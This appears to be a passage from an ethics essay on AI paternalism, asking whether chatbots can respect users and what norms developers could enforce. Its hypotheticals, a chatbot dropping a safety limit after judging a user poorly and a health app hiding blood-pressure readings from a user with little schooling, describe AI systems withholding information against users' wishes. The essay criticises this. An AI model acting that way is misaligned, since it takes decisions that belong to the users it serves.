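An accurate estimate doesn't excuse everything a chatbot might say. On Cornell's view, it would be an insult to tell a user who left school early that 70% of people with their schooling wouldn't understand the full answer, even if the figure were correct.

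### Norms for systems that may have no attitudes

One position avoids most of these disputes by holding that AI systems can't literally respect or disrespect anyone, because respect requires recognizing someone as a person whose claims matter. On this view, there are still standards such systems ought to meet. A courthouse with steps and no ramp has no attitude toward people in wheelchairs, but it ought to have a ramp. People who call the building disrespectful may be speaking loosely, but their complaint is correct.

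Some norms for chatbots can take the same form as a rule that a building must have a ramp. The questions that separate useful adaptation from talking down can serve as such norms, because they concern only the answer and its reader. Users should also be able to get the full version of an answer. Developers, not the systems themselves, are responsible for compliance, and they can check for violations by comparing answers.

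Attitudes can still matter on this view. Turner points out that we may care about a paternalist's motives because they help us judge whether the reasons for interfering are good. If a single low estimate of the user caused the missing temperature limit, we should expect similar omissions in answers about medicines and contracts, but if the cause was the way the model usually words household tips, those answers may be fine. The view assumes that no AI system could recognize a person's claims in the relevant sense. Someone who accepts that models can have functional attitudes could ask why they couldn't also have functional respect, meaning states that make them defer to users on matters that are the users' to decide.

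Health apps are a natural place to apply such norms, and ethicists already discuss AI paternalism in them. Suppose a blood pressure app stops showing a user their readings because it predicts the readings would worry them. On Quong's account, whether this is paternalistic depends on whether the app can make a negative judgment about the user. On Cornell's, it depends on what withholding the readings conveys, which may be nothing if the user doesn't notice. But either way, the app has taken over a decision about the user's own body.

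If the user had asked not to see the figures, the app would be carrying out the user's decision. An app that hid them because the user had left school at fifteen would be acting without permission. It would also be relying on weak evidence, since people with little schooling can learn what a reading of 180 means. The user could object on both grounds without knowing whether the app had any opinion of them.
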